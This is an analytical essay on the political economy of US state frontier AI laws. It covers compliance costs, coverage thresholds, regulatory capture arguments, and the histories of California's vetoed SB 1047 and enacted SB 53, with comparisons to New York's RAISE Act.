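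Legal liability depends on the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The June 2025 version of RAISE set fines of 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which Rinehart put at $5 million to $15 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they would be $50 million to $150 million. California's SB 53 is much milder. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. Neither law's fines include what a company might owe victims under ordinary law if its model contributed to a disaster.

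Disclosure can also harm developers if it gives competitors useful information. Legislators have tried to limit this risk. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, partly to protect trade secrets, and that the state publishes only anonymous summaries. This reduces the risk to developers but leaves outsiders with less information.

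A rule can also stop a developer from releasing a model, or force it to change the model first. O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as producing reports, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. Substantive costs can be large. They cite an estimate that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% to the cost of steel. A duty to publish a safety framework imposes few substantive costs. A ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models, which the June 2025 version of RAISE contained, could impose very large ones, depending on how a court interpreted "unreasonably".

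These amounts also matter for the collective action explanation. In the earlier model, a rule leaves all n developers better off if nb is greater than c, where c is each developer's cost and b is what one developer's safeguard is worth to each of them. With five developers and a cost of $1 million each, b only has to exceed $200,000. A company that believes a rival's accident could wreck its business should readily accept such a rule. If the rule also costs each developer $30 million in delay, b has to exceed $6.2 million. So when developers who say they believe in the risk oppose a rule that mostly requires paperwork, they are probably worried about something else, such as stricter rules that might follow.

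### Who falls above the thresholds

The first test in California's law is how much computation a developer used. The threshold is 10^26 operations, which includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. Reaching it would take about 116 days with 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 useful operations a second. The Future Society estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a fifth of that amount.

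The second test is revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones. Together, the two tests divide developers into four groups.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
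| No model above 10^26 operations | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| A model above 10^26 operations | Must publish a report with each new frontier model and respect whistleblower protections | Must also publish a safety framework and run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

New York ended up with the same tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research by universities.

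Very few companies pay under rules like these. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. The European Union has a lower threshold, 10^25, for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, but according to the think tank interface, the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected only 5 to 15 providers to be covered at any time. California's privacy regulations, by contrast, could require risk assessments from as many as 52,326 businesses, Rinehart reports, at an official estimate of $6,768 each, or about $354 million in total. A frontier law concentrates its costs on a handful of companies that can afford both to comply and to hire lobbyists.

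The tests classify some companies oddly. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is not a large developer, however powerful its model, while a small laboratory owned by a technology giant is one because its parent's revenue counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the test on a company's annual spending on AI research or computation, which would cover the rich start-up.

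They also doubt that training computation is a good measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it spent more computation on each answer. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawyers could also argue about whether the total includes computation from a model used to write training data for another, or from a failed training run that was restarted halfway through. Companies near the threshold have a reason to count in whatever way keeps them below it.

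As computation gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations with models well behind the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that model thresholds eventually catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply. California's revenue test would protect those firms from the costlier duties, but a law with only a computation test would give them good reason to join the opposition.

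### Who gains

If a rule works, the public gains the most in total, but each person gains very little. For example, a rule that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would be worth $50 million a year, or about 15 cents per American. These numbers are invented, and the figure would be much larger if a catastrophe were more likely or could kill millions of people.

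Auditors and outside evaluators gain customers, though their trade is small at present. At The Future Society's highest price for an outside evaluation, €410,201, evaluating one model a year from each of 15 companies would bring in about €6 million. But each evaluator would depend heavily on the rule, so together they might defend it hard despite the small revenue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies certify developers, and that certified developers get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certifiers and developers would both gain, possibly at the expense of people who might otherwise have sued.

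Deployers gain if the law makes the developer responsible for flaws that deployers could not have found. But they can also lose, since developers may pass on their costs or release models later. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* made this argument against RAISE on behalf of start-ups in areas such as drug discovery and education.

A developer that already does what the rule requires pays little extra, while a competitor that cut corners has to catch up. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors of RAISE pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily joined the EU's code of practice. In their view, this disproved the claim that leading developers could not comply with RAISE. Their point about cost is reasonable, but the voluntary sign-ups also suggest that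 such a rule would change the largest companies' behaviour less than its supporters might hope.

Governments and taxpayers pay for frontier AI rules and also gain from them. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature listed "unknown but potentially significant" costs for enforcing the whistleblower protections and for running a public computing cluster at the University of California, if the state ever sets one up. University researchers would gain from the cluster. New York has the industry pay more of the cost by funding its enforcement office with fees from developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

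### How one winner changes the coalition

In Olson's problem, many people with small stakes lose to a few with large ones. Suppose a rule costs five developers $10 million each and gives 40 million people a benefit worth $5 each. The benefits total $200 million, four times the $50 million cost, but the rule will probably fail because only the developers have enough at stake to lobby. That outcome can change if just one developer gains from the rule.

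Now suppose that one of the five would gain $15 million overall, because it already complies and the rule would bring it customers who care about safety. The other four would still lose $10 million each. Together they have more at stake than the supporter, but they have a free-rider problem of their own, because each would prefer the other three to pay for the campaign. The supporter has more at stake than any single opponent and doesn't need anyone else to contribute. It can pay for lobbyists and give money to safety groups that already speak for the 40 million.

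If the supporter's $15 million gain comes from customers who leave the other four companies, those four now stand to lose $55 million in total and will fight the rule harder. The supporter also gets much influence over the rule's text. Suppose an amendment would raise each person's benefit from $5 to $8 but eliminate the supporter's gain. The public should want the amendment, but the coalition would lose its only member with money.

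The same coalition could also pass a bad rule. If the public's benefit were 50 cents each, or $20 million in total, the gains would be $35 million and the losses $40 million, even if none of the supporter's gain came from its rivals. The supporter would lobby just as hard. So we cannot tell from the coalition alone whether the rule is worth having.

### The capture charge

George Stigler would have expected a supporter like that. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products, handing out subsidies or fixing prices. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser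 where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway freight travelled long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

The economist Bruce Yandle added the public-spirited supporters in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain from the same laws because their legal competitors are closed. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' moral argument in public, while the bootleggers help less visibly. The two groups do not have to meet or like each other. In the example above, the developer that gains $15 million is the bootlegger and the safety groups are the Baptists.

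Opponents of a rule can build the same kind of alliance. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000. One contract included plans to recruit people to "champion responsible AI". Investors had money at stake, while some of the people they hoped to recruit presumably believed sincerely in open technology or small business.

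Regulatory capture, which Sacks alleged against Amodei's plan, is a more serious charge than having a bootlegger in the coalition. Sébastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, makes the same charge against AI rules in *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, published in the Washington Examiner. He calls them "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats" and compares them with the banking rules after the 2008 crisis, which he says large banks could afford and small banks could not. He offers no data. He also recalls that whenever he asked who was lobbying for lighter regulation, he was told it was the largest firms, which counts against the idea that large firms want strict rules to keep others out.

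There is good evidence that a broad law can hurt small firms more than large ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor counts. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU users fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising. Chen, Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, found that the law reduced exposed companies' profits by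 about 8% on average. Small technology companies did worse than average, and the effect on the largest ones was not statistically significant.

A fixed cost of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $10 million. But California's and New York's frontier laws exempt the smaller company from their main duties, and from the whole law if it has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laws are therefore poorly suited to keeping small start-ups out of the market. The data-protection evidence is a good reason to include a revenue threshold, but it gives little reason to oppose a law that already has one.

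The charge is still plausible for a challenger that has just passed $500 million, and for makers of open-weight models. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the federal reporting rule would burden open-source projects disproportionately because such projects don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession. Deployers might also decide that only a large developer's model is safe to buy, as websites kept the largest suppliers in 2018.

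A captured rule may also be a weak one. If developers persuade legislators to require only what they already do, no rival suffers much and the public gains little. The developers can then say that the law covers them, and perhaps use that as a reason to resist stronger rules. Low compliance costs are therefore as much a reason to suspect capture as high costs that fall on competitors.

Regulatory capture is difficult to prove. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one form of it, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations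 cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the view that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. However, a company that wanted to capture a regulator might prefer private meetings, and citations do not show whom the regulator listened to. Tran and colleagues also repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match a group's preferences even if that group has not captured the regulator.

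For AI laws, one would want evidence that industry pressure changed the text and that the change made the rule worse for the public. It is not enough to show that a company supports a law or gains from it.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

The choice of whom to regulate can affect safety itself. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a general-purpose developer first brings a model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can raise its safety further. They share the revenue, which is higher when the final product is better. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

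In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for. If the developer brings safety to x and the specialist brings it to y, their payoffs are

developer: d × r × y − k₁x²

specialist: (1 − d) × r × y − k₂(y − x)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, d is the developer's share of that revenue, and k₁ and k₂ determine how fast each side's costs rise. Suppose r is 4, the two sides split revenue equally, and k₁ and k₂ are both 1. With no rule, each side adds one unit of safety, because a second unit would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 2, and each side's payoff is 3.

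Now suppose the law requires only the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 1.8, which is below the product's current level of 2. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 1.8 alone. The specialist still earns slightly more than its costs, so it complies, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

| Rule | Developer brings safety to | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
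|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 2, specialist must reach 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, where strong rules bind both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did with no rule. Each had underinvested because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but kept only half the revenue from it. The rule solves this collective action problem because each company can rely on the other to do more.

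The example keeps the equal split of revenue, but in Laufer and colleagues' model the two sides bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. The specialist would surely ask for more than half in the second row. Laufer and colleagues still find that weak rules on the specialist alone backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that without the rule the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. A more important limitation is that customers pay for safety in this model. They may not pay much to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, and if a developer was already investing nothing in that kind of safety, the rule can't make it invest less.

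In the model, general-purpose developers also have a reason to tell legislators to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. In the second row, the developer does less work and earns more, at the specialist's expense. The advice may be sincere, and there are respectable arguments for it, but a developer that gives it is also asking for a rule that shifts costs to others.

### Will AI make compliance cheap?

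O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, both argue that much of the cost of regulation will fall as AI improves. They expect AI systems to run safety evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators with little human help. If they are right, small firms will have less to fear from fixed costs, and the charge of regulatory capture will be somewhat weaker.

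One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI tools can do the compliance work for less than a set price. A legislature could then pass a law early without imposing its full costs at once. But it would have to decide who determines whether the tools are good enough, and companies that dislike the rule would have an incentive to say they are not. A serious risk might also arise before the tools are ready.

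The law professor Paul Ohm goes further and thinks compliance costs could fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain, which seems right for frontier rules. Paperwork and testing are already cheap for large developers on every estimate above, and using a chatbot to write a safety report in an hour does not help a company that has to keep its model off the market for six weeks.

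Cheaper compliance could also affect how long a rule lasts. If software does the work of the compliance staff and auditors who might have defended the rule, companies will have less reason to oppose it, but fewer people will defend it.

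## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 was the first bill imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers to pass an American state legislature. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The text changed a lot over those months, so we can see which changes, if any, persuaded people to support it.

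### What the bill required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. *SB 1047* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), an analysis for legislators, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any model that then existed.

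SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled, all before training began. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

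The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine was 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million in computation, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), had complained in April that the penalties "could amount to many millions". But the standard of conduct was "reasonable care", which ordinary negligence law already requires of companies.

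### Whose costs the amendments cut

Most of the amendments made the bill cheaper for somebody, though a few made it more expensive.

| Version | Change | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | The shutdown duty no longer reached copies under open licences | Makers of open-weight models gained |
| Committee, 18 June | Developers could no longer avoid the other duties by certifying a model as harmless before training it | Developers of harmless models lost |
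| Committee, 18 June | From 2028, developers needed an auditor's certificate before release | Developers lost, auditors gained |
| Final | Audits moved forward to 2026, but release no longer depended on a certificate | Developers would pay sooner but faced less delay |
| Final | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared | Developers gained, since their fees would have paid for it |
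| Final | Fine-tuned models counted only above $10 million | Start-ups that adapt other companies' models gained |
| Final | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | All covered developers gained |
| Final | Developers and cloud companies no longer had to publish uniform prices | Large sellers gained, small customers lost |

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains why the committee changed the shutdown duty in June. A company can switch off a model it sells access to, but not copies of an open model that the public has downloaded. The committee therefore limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

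Developers of open models still faced a harder problem: they stayed responsible if someone else made a safe model dangerous, unless that party had used a very large amount of computation. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. It cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one for every 65 million in the original training. The final standard of reasonable care reduced this burden but did not remove it, and it fell mainly on companies such as Meta that give their models away.

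The abolished exemption is an odd case because it was meant to save developers money. CalChamber had called it a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to show that it was harmless but could not train the model until it had shown this. So the committee removed it, and the bill then required every developer of a covered model to carry out the full risk assessment.

Removing the Frontier Model Division addressed a different criticism. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that such an office would slowly become a tool of groups that AI threatens. In his scenario, catastrophes are rare and the office has little to do. Parents begin teaching their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The office regulates the same models and wants to keep its budget, so it reviews the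 developer's safety paperwork again. Ball also noted that the office could lower the computation threshold for fine-tuned models without limit. The $10 million minimum largely fixed that, though another state agency kept the power to change the computation thresholds.

If Ball is right, distributional conflict follows once a law passes, whatever its drafters intended. That is plausible, but there was little sign of such conflict in 2024. The committee's June analysis lists no teachers' union among the bill's registered supporters.

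### Who took which side

That analysis lists 39 supporters and 19 outright opponents, none of them a frontier developer. Trade associations spoke for the developers at that stage, and the developers sent most of their own letters over the summer.

Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Google objected too. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if he amended it, and asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division and rely more on penalties after harm had occurred. On 21 August, after the amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government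 should handle rules that affect national security.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have had similar legal duties under the bill but reached different conclusions about it. Anthropic's cost of complying was probably lower because it already had a detailed safety policy, but OpenAI had one as well. Wiener described the whole bill as a way to "codify" what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If he was right, the companies were mainly objecting to enforcement, since the bill would have added a fine of 10% of computing costs to promises that carried none.

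| Group | Position | Direct effect of the final bill on it | Does its position fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed | All the duties and the risk of fines | Yes |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | The same duties | Partly |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | None, but its companies might grow past the thresholds or rely on open models | Partly |
| Start-ups | Divided | None for almost all of them | Partly |
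| CalChamber's allies outside technology | Opposed | None | No |
| Safety groups | Sponsored the bill | No money, but the policy they exist to promote | Yes |
| Service workers' and performers' unions | Supported | The same small share of safety as everyone else | No |
| Elon Musk, owner of the developer xAI | Supported | All the duties | No |
| Eight California Democrats in Congress | Asked for a veto | None, though several had technology companies in or near their districts | Partly |

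The opponents without a stake in the bill included the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that put up barriers around roadworks. None of their members was going to spend $100 million training a model. They often sign CalChamber's letters, and presumably expect CalChamber to sign theirs. This is Olson's small, organised group plus a standing alliance that lets an industry add other groups' names to its opposition with little effort.

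Start-ups were on both sides. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter of opposition with more than 100 founders, while small companies such as Elicit and Depict.ai registered in support. Some founders feared that large developers would stop releasing open models, which would hurt start-ups even if the bill's requirements never applied to them. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group with Google and Amazon among its backers, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Google's allies would be unlikely to make this argument if Google expected to gain from the bill, so their opposition is evidence against the capture charge.

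The unions' support is the hardest to explain by material interest. SEIU California, which represents service workers, registered its support, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 film and television figures later asked Newsom to sign. Performers had more to gain from two other bills, which restricted the use of digital copies of actors and which Newsom signed that September. Wilson's scheme would predict that those bills would succeed because they gave a small group a specific benefit, and that SB 1047 would fail because it gave everyone a slightly lower chance of a disaster that had not happened. Performers who campaigned for SB 1047 anyway must have had other reasons, such as a belief in the risk or a general distrust of AI companies.

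The same goes for the more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies who urged Newsom to sign the bill. Many of them held shares in the companies it would have regulated.

### Would companies have left California?

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on CalChamber's website, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave. It did not estimate how many companies would go, saying the loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was young. Instead, it listed what the state could lose, including $1.86 billion in income tax. But that figure covers all 111,259 workers in a category that includes most physical, engineering and life sciences research. Very few of them worked for a company near the bill's thresholds.

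Leaving California would not have exempted a developer from the bill, which defined developers by the models they trained and did not mention where they were based. The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* likewise describes the bill as covering companies doing business in California. A developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would have had to pay for both the move and compliance. Amodei dismissed the threats to move as theatre and negotiating leverage.

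To avoid SB 1047, a company would have had to leave the California market. The state has about 12% of the country's population, so a developer with $1 billion in annual US sales, spread evenly by population, would have given up about $120 million a year. The highest estimate of first-year paperwork costs under New York's RAISE bill was about $1.1 million. Even if SB 1047 had cost ten times that, complying would have been far cheaper than leaving. A developer might still have withheld one risky model, as Meta did in July 2024 when it kept a new model out of the European Union because of uncertainty over the rules there.

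A court might have narrowed the bill's reach. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. But SB 1047 also imposed duties before training began, and a company that trained its models in another state could have argued that California had no authority to regulate the training.

The claim that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California is stronger for future companies than for existing ones. A founder choosing between San Francisco and Austin might take the bill as a sign of stricter laws to come, and nothing in its text could rule those out. California has since put SB 53, another frontier AI law, into force, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against an exodus, since SB 53 requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

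### Should only Washington have acted?

Fear of bearing the cost of regulation alone was a poor reason to prefer a federal rule to SB 1047, although the demand for one sounds like conditional cooperation. The bill would have covered all the important American rivals, because they all sold in California. It might have missed foreign rivals, above all Chinese developers with no business in the state, but a federal law would have had trouble reaching them as well.

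There were other reasons to prefer federal regulation: federal agencies have secret intelligence about weapons and hostile governments, and one national rule is cheaper to follow than several state rules. The eight members of Congress objected instead that the science of testing models was too immature for the bill's requirements, an objection that would also apply to a federal law.

Opponents' later actions make it easier to judge whether they wanted a national rule or no rule at all. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which was a request for fewer binding rules. It then asked California to toughen SB 53, which suggests that its objection to state law was not a fixed principle either. Andreessen Horowitz went on to campaign for Congress to override state laws. Anthropic, which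 had been willing to accept a state bill in 2024, later drafted a federal one.

Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed that Congress prohibit states from regulating AI models. Ball thought regulators should address people's conduct with AI rather than the models themselves, so his objection did not depend on whether others regulated first.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but he did not expect it to. After the veto he complained of its "continuing paralysis". If he was right, demanding a federal rule in 2024 had the same practical effect as demanding no rule, whatever the person demanding it believed.

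### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main objections. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. Second, it ignored how people used a model, applying the same strict standards to basic functions as to critical decisions. Third, it was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

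In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Taken at face value, the message contradicts the collective action argument that OpenAI had made to Wiener five weeks earlier.

The first objection is also hard to reconcile with the lobbying. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is a broader law that binds more companies, which start-ups and their investors would have hated. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold and adds a revenue test, so he was willing to accept a size threshold. But SB 53 left out the annual audits, shutdown duty and large fines that had made SB 1047 expensive.

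The second objection is closer to what the industry wanted. CalChamber's coalition had complained that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". A developer can profit if regulators target applications instead, as the model by Laufer and colleagues showed, but many people with nothing to gain also favor that approach.

Two weeks before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source AI. The veto message does not mention open source. It opens with the boast that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure that also appears in the Encina study. The bill's sponsors used the same figure in their press release on the veto, so the overlap with the study is weak evidence that the governor's office copied it from the lobbyists.

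CalChamber thanked Newsom for the veto the same day and later listed it among its major policy wins for 2024. Newsom vetoed 21 of the 51 bills that CalChamber opposed and that reached his desk that year, or 41%, compared with about one in six of all bills. The gap suggests that business opposition mattered, although CalChamber may tend to oppose bills he would have vetoed anyway. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was willing to regulate the industry.

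This evidence cannot establish why Newsom vetoed the bill. California's disclosure forms show which bills a company lobbied on and its total spending, but not how much it spent on each bill or what it said. Newsom may have believed the reasons he gave in his veto message. He may have feared losing tax revenue or donors, wanted to keep the industry friendly for a national campaign, or trusted the academics and members of Congress who told him the bill was premature. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded. She was also one of the best-known AI researchers in the state, which made her an obvious choice for any governor.

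### The five questions

1. Did positions change when others acted? The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with a lower computation threshold than California's. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 three weeks later, and Google and Meta did not soften. This counts slightly against conditional cooperation. It is a weak test, because the European duties for general-purpose models were still a year away and nobody yet knew what they would involve.

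2. Do the sides match who pays and who gains? They do for most of the developers, which had the most at stake. They match badly for the unions, the employees, Musk and the roadworks companies. Distributional conflict explains the core of the opposition better than it explains the support.

3. What changed just before passage? The sponsors cut the developers' costs, and Anthropic, which had named its terms in advance, came round. Its terms concerned the text, not what its rivals or other governments did. The other large developers held out, and the bill lost ground among legislators even as it became milder. The Senate had passed it 32–1 in May but approved the final version only 30–9, with a vote of 48–16 in the Assembly, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records. No AI disaster occurred that might have given Wiener the public demand that Wilson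 thought such a law needs.

4. Did the rule survive others' defection? It never took effect, so there was nothing to survive. An override of the veto needed two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate and was six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980. The coalition was large enough to pass a bill but not to do without the governor.

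5. Does the text provide for monitoring and reciprocity, or for exemptions and compensation? It provided for both. Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would have shown whether rivals were complying. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so one company's improvements might have raised the standard for the rest. (If all of them had been careless, the comparison would have protected them.) The $100 million threshold spared small companies, and the bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to help start-ups and academics. That looks like compensation, but the legislature had not set aside any money for it.

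## State laws since 2025: California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 was the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and New York and Illinois soon adopted laws built on its text. Colorado passed a different kind of AI law in 2024, which bound many ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, but replaced it before it took effect.

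### How SB 53 became cheap enough to pass

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, its incident reports and whistleblower protections, and its plan for a public computing cluster. It left out the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

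The bill became milder still in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents. They deleted an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a danger has no protection under this law. They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer would not have to report that a spy had copied its best model unless the theft led to death or injury.

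Most large developers were already doing much of what SB 53 still required. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote to legislators that it would formalise practices that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft also followed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that most frontier companies, though not Meta, had signed the EU's code of practice, which obliged them to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. A company that had written a framework for the EU could adapt it for California at little extra cost. The EU code therefore helped SB 53, probably by making compliance cheaper. There is little sign that developers had been waiting for their rivals to accept European rules before accepting Californian ones.

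Anthropic's letter also contains the best evidence for the collective action explanation. The company warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and it praised SB 53 for "creating a level playing field". Under the theory, a company that a rule would bind should support it for this reason. But SB 53 makes companies more equal in what they disclose than in how careful they are, because a developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development.

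Other developers' positions are less clear. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* cites a Politico report that companies such as OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI lobbied against it. Both reports could be right, since a company can object in private and leave public opposition to its trade associations. By September 2025, five groups opposed the bill outright and four opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The land title and roadworks associations that had opposed SB 1047 were not among them.

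CalChamber and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that the main duties applied only to large companies. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. Someone who feared free riding would want the law to cover DeepSeek, but so would someone who wanted to raise a challenger's costs. The same letter asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and for less frequent reporting. Legislators had already dropped the audits and nine-tenths of the maximum fine, and the three associations still opposed the bill, which suggests that many of their members wanted no law at all. (A lobbyist also has good reason to keep objecting while there is anything left to win.)

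According to the California Legislature, the Assembly voted 45–7 for SB 53, compared with 48–16 for SB 1047. SB 53, the milder bill, drew fewer than half as many votes against but no more in favour. The Senate's earlier 37–0 vote on SB 53 is less informative because the bill did not yet contain its main disclosure duties.

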